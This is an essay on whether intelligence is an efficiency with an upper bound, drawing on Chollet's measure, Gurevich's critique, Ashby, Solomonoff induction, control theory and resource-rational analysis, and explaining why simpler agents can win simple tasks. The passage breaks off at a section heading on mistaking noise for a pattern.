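# Efficiency limits on intelligence: why a less intelligent agent can win at a simple task, and what that means for comparing minds

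## What does it mean to call intelligence an efficiency?

An efficiency is the ratio of a process's output to its input. One tradition in artificial intelligence (AI) and in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, treats intelligence as such a ratio. On this view, an agent (an animal, person or machine that takes in information and acts towards a goal) is intelligent to the extent that it gets a lot of successful action out of a little information and experience. In everyday speech, people use the word more loosely, and often call someone intelligent for what they know or how well they perform, however they came to do so. The difference matters to anyone comparing minds or guessing how far machine intelligence can go, because an efficiency may have a maximum, whereas knowledge can keep accumulating.

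In March 2026 François Chollet, an AI researcher who specialises in measuring what AI systems can do, argued for this view in a series of social-media posts, which the blog Noahpinion later quoted at length. He was objecting to talk of future machines with an IQ of 10,000. "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound," he wrote, and raising it is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller. Roundness, unlike height, has a maximum. One standard measure of it is sphericity, the surface area of a sphere with the same volume as the shape, divided by the shape's own surface area. A sphere scores 1, the maximum, and a cube already scores about 0.81.

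The posts run together several claims that could be true or false separately:

1. Intelligence is a conversion efficiency: how much successful action or new skill an agent gets from a given amount of information and experience.
2. This efficiency has a maximum, the optimality bound.
3. Humans are close enough to the bound that further improvement would be marginal. Chollet implies this more than he states it, and he grants that even smart individuals are not quite there.
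4. Machines will have other advantages, such as faster processing, unlimited working memory and perfect recall, mostly because they lack biological bottlenecks.
5. Humans can get most of those advantages too, by using tools outside their heads.

A ratio need not have an upper limit; the price of gold per ounce, for example, has none. If intelligence does have a limit, humans are not necessarily near it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, saw no a priori reason to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound, and thought that people might build systems that generalise better than they do. The 2026 posts are consistent with that, but they make the remaining gap sound small, and the ball metaphor doesn't quantify it.

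The claim about tools could be wrong even if the claims before it are right. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, a reply to the posts, Towell agrees that speed, memory and recall are separate from the conversion ratio, but denies that a notebook makes up for a narrow working memory. A person who writes down 500 variables can look up any of them, but can still relate only about seven at a time. On this account, the person would be unable to find patterns that exist only across all 500 together.

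### Two chess players with one rating

Suppose that two players have the same chess rating, but one reached it after 100 games and the other after 100,000. They are equally skilled, because skill is how well an agent performs a particular task, however it came to do so. But the first player seems to be a much better learner, having needed a thousandth of the experience.

That verdict leaves out what each player knew before the first game. The quick learner may have spent ten years playing shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, or it may be a program whose author gave it a library of openings. An agent's prior is what it knows or assumes before it meets a task, and a rich enough prior can replace almost any amount of practice. Chollet's complaint about AI research in 2019 was that developers could use unlimited priors or unlimited training data to "buy" any level of skill without giving the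 system much ability to generalise.

Observers can reasonably infer that a person who plays chess well has some general ability. No one is born knowing chess, so the person must have learned it using an ability that would also have served for other things. The inference fails for a machine that acquired its skill in a different way. Chollet concludes that skill at any single task does not demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn many different tasks.

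He therefore distinguishes the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program", the fixed program that the system produces for a given task. Ordinary speech merges the two. A procedure that trains neural networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a network it has finished training for one game is a skill program. A hand-written chess engine is also only a skill program, since any intelligence that went into it was the programmers'.

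### Chollet's formula

Chollet's definition, in words, is that the intelligence of a system is its efficiency at acquiring skills over some range of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. Lightly simplified in notation, the formula is

$$I = \operatorname{Avg}_{T}\left[\,\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD}{P + E}\right]$$

Here T is a task, and the average runs over every task in the chosen scope. The threshold θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, one possible sequence of situations, responses and feedback during training, and p is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the learner reaches the threshold, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses half the credit.

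The fraction at the end carries the idea of efficiency. Its three terms are generalisation difficulty (GD), priors (P) and experience (E), and Chollet measures all of them in lengths of computer programs. The algorithmic complexity of a string, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. H(a | b) is the length of the shortest program that outputs a when it has b to work from. Write Sol for the shortest program that reaches the threshold on new situations, Train for the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and S₀ for the learner as it stood before training. Then

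$$GD = \frac{H(Sol \mid Train, S_0)}{H(Sol)} \qquad P = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid S_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the original learner and the simplest rule that fits the training data, taken together. Chollet illustrates the gap with points on a line. A learner sees −0.75 labelled false and 0.15 labelled true, and the simplest rule is "true if above zero". That rule gets the next point wrong, because −0.1 is labelled true. A program that stored both earlier points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

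The prior is the share of the solution that the learner contained at the start. Experience is the relevant information in the training that was new to the learner, summed over the training steps and, like the other terms, divided by H(Sol). What counts as new depends on the learner, so if a fast learner takes in everything after ten steps and a slow one needs a hundred, Chollet counts ten steps for the fast learner and a hundred for the slow one.

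Suppose the chess solution is 1,000 bits long and both players start with 100 of those bits, so P is 0.1 for each. The quick player absorbs the other 900 bits the first time they come up, so E is 0.9 and the denominator is 1. The slow player misses or forgets most lessons and meets each one ten times as if for the first time. Its experience comes to 9,000 bits, so E is 9 and the denominator is 9.1. If the generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both, the quick player's fraction is 0.5 and the slow player's is about 0.055.

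The gap is ninefold although one of them played a thousand times as many games, because Chollet counts information rather than games, and most of the 100,000 games taught nothing. (The slow player would probably lose ground in the numerator as well. The simplest rule that fits 100,000 games is likely to be closer to the finished solution than one that fits 100, which leaves less generalising to do.)

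Large priors lower a system's score by increasing the denominator of the fraction and limiting the numerator. Any part of the solution that the learner had at the start cannot be missing later, so generalisation difficulty is at most 1 − P, give or take a small constant. A chess program that starts with 950 of the 1,000 bits has a P of 0.95 and a generalisation difficulty of at most 0.05, so its fraction is at most about 0.053, even if it needs no training and beats every opponent. Only relevant knowledge has this effect, so knowing a lot of medieval history barely lowers a learner's score when the task is chess.

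Chollet's measure requires someone to choose the tasks and their values before computing a score, and he says this choice is subjective. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, wanted a universal measure that would place every agent on a single absolute scale. Under Chollet's measure, a comparison is fair only if the agents can learn the same tasks, start from similar priors, and can all reach a fixed threshold of skill. The more intelligent agent is the one that reaches the threshold with the least experience. For Chollet, comparing the highest level each agent can reach does not compare their intelligence. This is awkward for debates about superhuman AI, because the measure can't be used to decide whether a machine or a human is more intelligent at a level that only the machine can reach.

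### Can anyone calculate it?

The logician Yuri Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, examined the definition in a dialogue with an imaginary former student. The student asks whether "efficiency" means the human ability to grasp a concept from a few examples. Gurevich answers that it does, and that it also means adapting to moderate changes without extensive retraining, carrying knowledge over from one task to the next, and using less computing power. These do not obviously go together, and Chollet's formula has no term for computing power. The student likes the verbal definition very much. Gurevich doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but thinks it hard to deny that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

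Gurevich's objection to the mathematics is more damaging. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Theorists usually disregard this because switching languages changes the lengths by no more than a fixed constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and Chollet divides one length by another. Gurevich takes a task whose generalisation difficulty (GD) has a numerator of 1 and a denominator of 100, which gives 0.01. In a language that adds a million to every length, the same task has a GD of 1,000,001/1,000,100, which is almost 1, the maximum.

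The same shift also changes the rest of the fraction. Priors and experience are differences between lengths, so the added million cancels in their numerators but stays in their denominators. If P and E summed to 1 in the old language, they sum to about 0.0001 in the new one, and the whole fraction goes from 0.01 to about 10,000. A quantity that can change by a factor of a million can't be used to measure how near a learner is to an optimality bound. It is more useful for comparing two learners on one task, because the shift preserves the ratio between their totals of P and E. The slow chess player's total is still 9.1 times the quick one's. But the shift removes any difference in how much generalising each had to do.

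Fixing one sensible language would help in principle, but the lengths would still be uncomputable. Gurevich gives a short proof that no computable function even stays within a fixed distance of them. He doesn't think this defeats the approach, which in his view never really depended on the formalism. Gurevich also asked the computer scientist Leslie Valiant for his opinion. Valiant accepted that Chollet has a model, but wanted to know which real-world phenomenon it models. Chollet wanted something that would guide research, and had said he was not trying to give the one true definition.

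For practical use, he offered a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), made up of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle comes with a few worked examples, 3.3 on average, and the test-taker has three attempts at producing the right grid for a new case. The puzzles are meant to be unfamiliar to both the systems and the people who build them, and to require only what developmental psychologists think humans are born with, such as a sense of objects, goals, small numbers and simple geometry. ARC is designed to hold the formula's priors and experience fixed and low, so that differences in skill can be evidence of differences in efficiency. This works only to the extent that test-takers have had no other preparation.

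### Efficient with what?

Chollet's formula has information in its denominator. He considered that the most useful choice for AI research in 2019, but named several others: the computation a system uses to learn, the computation its finished program uses each time it runs, the time it takes, the energy it uses, and the risk it faces while collecting experience. These inputs often rise and fall together, because an agent that needs few trials usually also saves energy and avoids danger. They can also diverge, as when an animal that explores boldly learns quickly but risks being eaten.

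Which of the two chess players ranks as more efficient depends on the input being measured. Suppose the first is a person who takes an hour over each game, and the second is a program that plays one game a second. The person reaches the rating after 100 games, which take 100 hours, while the program needs 100,000 games but only about 28 hours. The person is therefore more efficient per game, and the program is more efficient per hour. If the person's brain runs on 20 watts and the program's hardware on 1,000, the person uses 2 kilowatt-hours and the program about 28, so the person is more efficient in energy. The ranking by money depends on wages and the price of electricity. These rankings don't contradict each other, because they measure different inputs, but calling one player "more efficient" without specifying the input has no definite meaning.

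Even Chollet's example of points on a line involves a trade-off of this kind. The program that stored every point generalised better from the same data than the program with the short rule, but it used more memory.

*Living Together* (2017), a paper on human and machine intelligence, proposes that when two agents have the same goal and the same information, the one that reaches the goal with fewer resources could count as the more intelligent. This reverses Chollet's comparison, which lets information vary and leaves out the other resources.

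What counts as an advantage "besides intelligence", as Chollet put it in his posts, also depends on which input is counted. A resource advantage is a gain from more speed, memory, data or copies while conversion efficiency stays the same. Suppose a machine thinks a thousand times faster than a person and learns equally much from each example. If the input is information, the machine has only a resource advantage and is no more intelligent than the person, but if the input is hours, it is a thousand times more efficient. Chollet's separation of intelligence from speed therefore depends on his decision to count information. That decision is defensible, but someone who cares about how soon a problem gets solved could reasonably count hours instead.

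### Older versions of the idea

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a founder of cybernetics, had a way of measuring intelligence in units of information some sixty years before Chollet. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) starts from the observation that producing answers is easy. Any random sequence, if long enough, contains all of them. Ashby calculated that the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air spell out a given equation, in a suitable code, over a hundred thousand times a second. A child who doodles the same equation is not a mathematician, because the child will doodle false equations just as readily, while a mathematician selects the true ones.

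Selection can be measured in bits, one for each halving of the possibilities. Ashby imagines choosing between the only two plumbers he knows, Brown and Green, which is a one-bit selection. His secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, a selection of 15.6 bits. The small choice has led to a larger one, and Ashby thought machines could amplify human intelligence by the same principle, much as a stoker with a shovel keeps a whole factory running. He thought unaided human intellect was as limited as human muscle, and noted that tests had found no one with an IQ above 200. He wrote that if machines amplified intellect by the same ratio as engines amplify a workman's power, a thinker could bring an IQ of a million to a problem. Chollet later described the idea of an IQ of 10,000, a hundredth of Ashby's figure, as a misconception.

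In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby (1961) stated that a selector can choose appropriately at a rate better than chance only by using information it has received and processed. People can make machines as intelligent as they please, Ashby held, but neither a machine nor a person can be more intelligent than its capacity to take in and process information allows. The description of an intelligent device as one that uses information "efficiently" comes from an introduction to the paper in Roger Conant's 1981 collection of Ashby's writings, and it fits Chollet's view better than Ashby's own summary does. Ashby's limit is on output for a given intake of information, so it rises when the intake rises. On his account, a machine with better senses and more processing power than a person can be more intelligent, whereas on Chollet's it may only have more resources.

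Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a first system slightly better than humans at solving problems, which would go on to design its own improved successors. By 2017, when he wrote *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he preferred to ask how the power of a cognitive system scales with more resources and further optimisation. A conversion ratio measured at a single level of resources and optimisation does not answer that question. Depending on the task, an agent that already makes the best possible use of its information may gain a great deal or almost nothing from having ten times as much.

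## Is there a limit to how efficient an agent can be?

Several mathematical results limit how much an agent can get out of the same information, and so limit its conversion efficiency. They apply to animals, people and machines, because the proofs depend only on facts about information and computation. But each result covers a particular kind of task, so inferring Chollet's single optimality bound for intelligence from them takes some care.

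### Thinking cannot replace missing data

Suppose that a lamp in the next room is equally likely to be on or off, and that a sensor shows its state correctly nine times out of ten. Information theorists measure uncertainty by entropy:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

Before anyone looks at the sensor, the lamp's entropy is 1 bit. Afterwards, one state has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, which leaves 0.469 bits, so the reading supplies 0.531 bits about the lamp. This quantity is the mutual information between the lamp and the reading, usually written I.

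Processing the reading can't increase it. That is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If a conclusion A depends on the world W only through the data D, then

$$I(W;A) \le I(W;D)$$

Someone who has both the data and the conclusion knows no more about the world than someone who has the data alone, because the conclusion came from the data. And someone who has both knows at least as much as someone who has only the conclusion. So the conclusion can't carry more information about the world than the data does.

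In the case of the lamp, nobody who has only the one reading can be right more than 90% of the time. Three independent readings would help, since the majority of them is right 97.2% of the time. Thinking three times about one reading would not. (An observer who knows that the owner is on holiday could do better, but that is information from another source.)

More data of the same kind can also fail to help. In the blog essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Raye points out that some causal structures produce identical observations. An agent that had only records to work from, even every record humanity has ever made, could not tell such structures apart. It would have to do an experiment.

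An agent can be limited by computation rather than data. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, took days to surpass what people had learned about the game over centuries. The forum post *Limits to Learning*, which argues that data set a fundamental limit to intelligence whatever the agent is made of, treats Go as a special case and attributes this speed to the virtually unlimited data the program got by playing against itself. But the rules of Go already determine which moves are best in every position, so those games contained no information about Go that the rules lacked. The program needed computation to turn the information it had into a form it could use, and the data processing inequality puts no limit on that kind of improvement.

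### Acting on information

A similar limit applies to action. Ashby had argued that no one can choose appropriately better than chance without information. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd proved a more exact result in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* about controllers, devices that push a system towards a desired state. They measured a controller's success by how much entropy it removes from the system, as a thermostat does when it narrows the range of temperatures a room might have. Low entropy isn't enough for good control, since a room reliably at an uncomfortable 50 degrees has it too, but a controller that can't reduce entropy can't keep a system in any particular state.

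Touchette and Lloyd compared two ways of acting. An open-loop controller acts blindly, without looking at the state of the system, while a closed-loop controller takes a measurement first. Write X for the system's initial state, C for the controller's state after the measurement, and ΔH for the entropy removed. Then

$$\Delta H_{\text{closed}} \le \Delta H_{\text{open}}^{\max} + I(X;C)$$

So measuring first can add at most one bit of entropy reduction for each bit of information gathered, beyond the most that blind action could achieve. *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, a longer paper by Touchette and Lloyd, gives a fairly intuitive proof. After the measurement, the controller receives no more information, so it acts blindly on the remaining uncertainty. The measurement reduces the uncertainty by I(X;C) on average, and the action can then reduce it by at most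 as much as a blind action can.

Suppose a controller has to turn the lamp off, and can only flip the switch or leave it alone. Acting blindly removes no entropy, since the lamp's state is still unknown after a flip. With a perfect sensor, the controller gathers one bit and always leaves the lamp off, which removes one bit of entropy. With the 90% sensor, it gathers 0.531 bits and leaves the lamp off 90% of the time, which removes the same 0.531 bits. If the switch had a setting that turned the lamp off whatever its state, the controller could remove the whole bit without a sensor.

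Touchette and Lloyd also defined a controller's efficiency as the extra entropy it removes divided by the information it gathers. In the example so far, the efficiency is 1. If the lamp is initially on only 20% of the time, the same sensor supplies 0.358 bits of information, but following it removes only 0.253 bits of entropy, so the efficiency falls to 0.71. An "on" reading is now less reliable than an "off" reading, but the controller has no action that makes use of the difference.

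Even in this simple theory, the efficiency can exceed 1, because the blind term in the inequality is a maximum over all starting conditions. Suppose an object is equally likely to be in any of four boxes, which is two bits of uncertainty. One lever moves the contents of boxes 1 and 2 into box 1 and leaves the others alone. A second lever moves the contents of boxes 3 and 4 into box 1, the contents of box 1 into box 3, and the contents of box 2 into box 4. Pulling either lever blindly removes half a bit. A controller that learns which pair of boxes holds the object gathers one bit, pulls the right lever and removes both bits. It therefore removes one and a half bits more than a blind pull does, using one bit of information. The inequality still holds, because a blind pull removes a full bit when the object is equally likely to be in either box of the pair that the lever moves into box 1.

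Some systems need a steady supply of information just to stay where they are. Touchette and Lloyd's example is a chaotic equation in which small uncertainties grow at every step. If every available action at least doubles the uncertainty, a controller must gather at least one bit per step to stop it growing. In their simulation, a controller held the system near its target from step 50 to step 150, and the instability came back as soon as they switched the controller off. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) points out that information-theoretic limits of this general kind hold for every stabilising controller that acts only on what has already happened, including one that learns, so better design doesn't get around them.

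### The ideal predictor

Prediction has at least one limit, which Hutter describes in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*: no predictor can expect to make fewer errors than one that knows the true probabilities and always predicts the most likely outcome. Real agents have to learn the probabilities, so it is more informative to ask how many extra errors they must make while learning.

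Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, described an ideal learner in 1964. It starts with every computer program that might be generating the data and gives a program L bits long a weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. The learner drops any program whose output conflicts with the data. It then predicts the next symbol by adding up the weights of the remaining programs that produce each possibility. This method combines two old ideas, keeping every explanation that fits the data and preferring the simple ones.

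Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give the bound on its errors. Write M for the probability that the ideal predictor gives to the symbol that actually comes next, and K for the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the sequence. If the sequence contains no randomness, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1 - M(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr) \le K \ln 2$$

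The left side is the total error over all time. The bound holds because the true program starts with a weight of 2 to the power −K and keeps it. The product of the probabilities the predictor gives to the symbols that occur can therefore never fall below that weight, which limits the number of bad predictions. If the shortest program is 100 bits long, the total error is at most 69. The predictor guesses wrong only when it gives the right symbol a probability of one half or less, so it makes at most 138 wrong guesses, however long the sequence continues.

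When the data are partly random, a similar bound limits the squared difference between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result justifying the method's use for long sequences of low complexity. For a short or complex sequence, the bound may exceed the number of symbols and so guarantee nothing.

Experience can greatly reduce the bound on an ideal learner's total error. Rathmanner and Hutter imagine a sequence that repeats a single image, and the image takes about a million bits to describe. At the start, the bound is of the order of a million. Once the learner has seen the whole image, the shortest program for the rest of the sequence only has to copy it, so the learner will make very few further errors.

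Solomonoff's bound guarantees that an ideal learner will do well, but it doesn't by itself prove that other learners must do worse. That requires a lower limit on errors, which Hutter gives. Suppose the truth is one of 1,024 candidate sequences, which between them begin with every possible pattern of ten 0s and 1s. Whatever a learner guesses, one candidate contradicts all of its first ten guesses, so no learner can guarantee fewer than ten errors. By Hutter's general bound, a predictor that starts by giving all the candidates equal weight will make no more than 13. On problems like this one, no learner can guarantee many fewer errors than the ideal learner.

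Nobody can build Solomonoff's predictor, however, because no computer program can calculate its predictions. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this by contradiction in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. If such a program existed, someone could use it to write a second program that works out which symbol the predictor gives the higher probability and outputs the other one. This second program has a fixed length, so the predictor's total error on the program's output should be finite. But the predictor gives the right symbol a probability of at most one half at every step, so the error grows without limit.

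An agent can approach the ideal by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when its output matches the data. Its estimates converge on the right answer, but nobody can tell how close they are at any moment.

Agents that act are harder to idealise than predictors. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, adds optimal decision-making to Solomonoff's predictor. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that the standard form of AIXI can't be approximated even in this way, though a version that only has to choose nearly optimal actions can be. AIXI also explores too little to correct a misleading prior, as Leike and Hutter note. For example, an agent that starts out convinced that a certain door leads to disaster may never open it, and so never discover its mistake.

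### A thousand tosses of a biased coin

The limits can leave little room for improvement, as in this simple case. A coin lands heads 70% of the time, independently on each toss, and a forecaster states a probability of heads before each of 1,000 tosses. The penalty for each toss is log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% always receives a penalty of 1 bit. A forecast of 90% receives 0.15 bits if the coin lands heads and 3.3 bits if it lands tails.

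A forecaster who knows the bias says 70% every time, and pays 0.515 bits for each head and 1.737 for each tail. The average is

$$0.7 \times 0.515 + 0.3 \times 1.737 \approx 0.881$$

so 1,000 tosses cost about 881 bits. No other forecast does better on average. This is irreducible error, the error that remains for every agent because the available information does not settle the outcome.

Now take a forecaster who knows only that the bias is constant. A simple method for this situation, the Krichevsky–Trofimov rule, needs nothing more than a count of the heads so far. After h heads in n tosses, it gives the next toss a probability of heads of

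$$\frac{h + \tfrac12}{n + 1}$$

The counting rule's estimate of the chance of heads starts at 50%, moves to 75% if the first toss is heads, and is 69.98% after 700 heads in 1,000 tosses. A learner's regret is how much worse it does in total than the best fixed rule chosen in hindsight, here the best single bias for the coin. The counting rule's regret after n tosses is at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, whatever sequence of heads and tails comes up, which is about 6 bits for 1,000 tosses.

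Rathmanner and Hutter discuss an older counting rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, which gives (h + 1)/(n + 2). The totals below assume that exactly 700 of the 1,000 tosses are heads.

| Forecaster | Total penalty (bits) |
|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 1,000 |
| Krichevsky–Trofimov rule | 887 |
| Laplace's rule | 886 |
| Knows the bias | 881 |

Laplace's rule does slightly better here, but its worst case is worse. If every toss is heads, its regret is about 10 bits, compared with just under 6 for Krichevsky–Trofimov.

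Learning the bias adds so little regret because the forecaster never needs to know it exactly. From a thousand tosses, the forecaster can distinguish only about 32 biases, roughly the square root of 1,000, and picking one out of 32 takes 5 bits. Doubling the number of tosses adds only half a bit to the maximum regret.

No agent, however intelligent, can do much better than the counting rule here. Knowing the bias saves 119 bits compared with knowing nothing about it, and the counting rule saves more than 95% of those. A more intelligent agent might start with a better guess and save most of the remaining 5 bits, but no agent can save the other 881. The result is similar if the agents only name heads or tails. An agent that knows the bias always says heads and makes 300 errors on average. An agent that names whichever side has come up more often, and guesses when they are tied, averages only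 about one more error.

The 881 bits are irreducible only for agents that know nothing but the results of past tosses. A machine that filmed each throw and calculated the coin's spin could do far better, but it would do so by using more information rather than by getting more out of the same information.

### Is there a best learner for every problem?

The counting rules do well because they assume that the tosses are independent and the bias constant. On other problems they can give absurd answers. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat an old objection that Laplace's rule gives a 10-year-old a probability of 11/12 of living another year, and an 80-year-old 81/82. Laplace had warned that his rule was only for someone who knew nothing else about the matter.

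The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight, all learners do equally well on cases they haven't yet seen. For example, if all eight sequences of three 0s and 1s are equally likely and a learner has seen 1, 1, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A learner that expects patterns to continue will be right half the time, and so will one that expects them to break. The same is true after any other beginning and for longer sequences. If the optimality bound were defined as the best learner's performance across all possible problems, it wouldn't single out any learner, because they would all tie.

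The usual reply is that our world is not a uniform draw from all possible problems. Giving every sequence the same probability amounts to assuming that the world is a series of fair coin tosses, in which the past gives no information about the future. Hardly any sequences contain a pattern. Of all the sequences of 1,000 bits, fewer than one in a million can be produced by a program even 20 bits shorter than the sequence itself.

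It isn't even clear what "uniform" should mean. Rathmanner and Hutter consider drawing 1,000 black or white balls from an urn, replacing each one before the next draw. Someone trying to assume nothing could treat every possible number of black balls as equally likely, or every possible sequence of colours. In the second case, nearly all the probability goes to sequences that are about half black, because there are so many of them. After 999 black balls in a row, someone who made the first assumption will be almost certain that the next is black too, while someone who made the second will still say 50%.

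Rathmanner and Hutter also argue that anyone can check that the world has structure. Compression programs that look for simple repeated shapes work particularly well on photographs of natural scenery, an embryo's early growth follows a doubling rule, and numbers with short descriptions turn up unusually often on the internet. As the philosopher David Hume argued, past regularities don't prove that the future will be regular. But that is a problem for every agent that learns, and I don't think it makes a world of fair coin tosses the more sensible assumption.

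The reply shows that some learners are better than others in a world like ours, but it doesn't identify a single best one. Solomonoff's weights depend on the programming language, as Gurevich found that Chollet's formula does. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest using a "natural" language, one that doesn't make complicated things look simple. But they admit that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural, and that choosing the most natural language is circular.

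Considering only worlds with short programs doesn't produce a best learner that anyone could build, either. For any predictor that runs on a computer, the method in Leike and Hutter's proof gives another program whose output contradicts the predictor at every step. So an optimality bound exists for a given set of tasks and prior, and changing either can change the bound and which agent comes closest to it.

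### Limits on computation and energy

Real agents also have limited time, memory, computation and energy, so a fairer standard for them is bounded optimality, which means doing as well as possible within those limits. For example, a chess player could in principle find the best move by searching every continuation to the end of the game, but there are more possible games than atoms in the universe. Raye makes a similar point about planning and scheduling problems, where the number of possible solutions grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists widely believe that many such problems have no fast general solution. If they are right, no agent can solve every case quickly, although a cleverer agent may find better shortcuts for particular cases.

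Physics also limits efficiency. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) uses the principle to derive a limit on how fast an agent with a fixed power supply can process information. By this reasoning, a 20-watt device at room temperature could erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. The principle applies only to operations that lose information, so a computer that never erased anything could in theory avoid releasing this heat. Other physical laws limit how fast signals travel, how many operations a system can perform per second and how much information fits into a given space.

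These are mostly limits on resources. They directly cap an agent's conversion efficiency only if we count energy or time as the input. They still allow one agent to have vastly more speed and memory than another.

### How far below the limit?

Chollet's conclusion that further improvement would be marginal depends on how close agents already are to their limit, and none of these results shows that. With the biased coin, a one-line rule gets within 1% of the best attainable score. With Rubik's cube, mathematicians have shown that 20 moves are enough from any starting position, and Rathmanner and Hutter note that human solvers are still far from this.

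The gap can be even larger. A short program can generate every 74th digit of π, another of Rathmanner and Hutter's examples, but someone who sees the digits without being told where they come from may not spot the pattern. The digits will then look random, and the person will guess about one in ten correctly. That is the best anyone can do on a truly random sequence, so the person may reasonably conclude that nobody could do better on this one. But if the program is 1,000 bits long, Solomonoff's predictor has a total error of less than 700 over the whole infinite sequence, so it is eventually right almost every time.

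## Why can a less intelligent agent win at a simple task?

A task is simple if a short rule performs close to the best possible level on it. Forecasting the biased coin is simple because counting heads gets within 1% of the best possible score. An agent that follows such a rule has almost no headroom, which is the gap between its performance and the best possible performance. An agent that is more intelligent in Chollet's sense can therefore do only slightly better, and it may do worse.

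The less intelligent agent might do as well or better for several reasons. Performance may have a ceiling, thinking may take a lot of time or energy, a flexible learner may mistake noise for a pattern, the simpler agent may have started with the right knowledge, or other agents may react to it in a way that helps it. Some of these produce a win and others only a tie.

### A ceiling on performance

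Noughts and crosses always ends in a draw if neither player makes a mistake. A child can learn to play it without mistakes, and then no opponent, however intelligent, can beat the child.

In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each option at random with a probability of one third will, on average, win a third of the rounds, lose a third and draw a third, whatever the opponent does. Someone who watched a single round could therefore easily see the random player beat an expert and wrongly conclude that the random player was more intelligent.

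Two agents that both reach a task's ceiling will tie with each other, but they may differ against other opponents. In rock paper scissors, a random player still only breaks even against someone who always plays rock, whereas an observant player would soon win every round. Similarly, a skilled player of noughts and crosses may know which openings most often trick a beginner.

Ceilings also make it hard to tell agents apart with a test. Suppose one agent answers 96% of easy questions correctly and another answers 99%, and their mistakes are independent. On a ten-question test, the weaker agent will tie with the stronger one about 63% of the time and beat it about 6% of the time. If the questions are harder, and the agents answer 30% and 80% of them correctly, the weaker one will tie or win only about 1% of the time.

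### The cost of thinking

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and agents lose points for the time and effort they spend. One agent applies a fixed rule and the other deliberates.

| Task | Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Fixed rule | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| Easy | Deliberator | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| Hard | Fixed rule | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
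| Hard | Deliberator | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The deliberator comes out ahead only if

$$a_D - 0.10 > a_R - 0.01 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad a_D - a_R > 0.09$$

where a_D is the deliberator's accuracy and a_R the rule's. The crossover is therefore an accuracy gain of 0.09. Deliberating gains 0.03 on the easy task, which is too little, and 0.50 on the hard one, which is plenty. Once the rule's own accuracy is above 0.91, even a deliberator that was always right couldn't make up the extra cost, because the headroom is smaller than the price of using it.

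The fixed rule wins on net score, but the deliberator would win on accuracy alone. The deliberator would also win on net score if a correct answer were worth more than 3, because its extra 0.03 of accuracy would then outweigh the difference in penalties. If faster hardware reduced the penalty for deliberating from 0.10 to below 0.04, the deliberator would win the easy task at the original stakes without having become any better at using information.

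An agent is bounded-optimal if no other program that its machine could run would do better in the same environment. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed this standard as a replacement for perfect rationality, which requires the best action at every instant. No agent can achieve perfect rationality in a non-trivial environment, because computing takes time. They also rejected a weaker standard, which requires only that an agent eventually find the choice that would have been right when it started thinking. A chess program could meet that standard even if it took 10⁵⁰ times too long to choose a move.

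The psychologists Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, applied the idea to human thought. In simplified notation, the best method h for making a decision is the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of using } h]$$

where u is the value of the result. This is the calculation in the table above, with u equal to 1 for a correct answer. The cost includes whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. One of their examples is a person who has to pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. The second gamble pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the other five. One of those might have been better, but finding out would have taken effort.

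People may not strike the best balance. In experiments where they judge which way a cloud of dots is moving and earn points for both speed and accuracy, they collect more evidence before answering than is optimal. Lieder and Griffiths accept that it is too early to know how well people use their limited resources, and present their approach as a method for building models. In *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, Rahnev (2020) criticizes them for sometimes going beyond the method and claiming that people really are resource-rational.

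### Mistaking noise for a pattern

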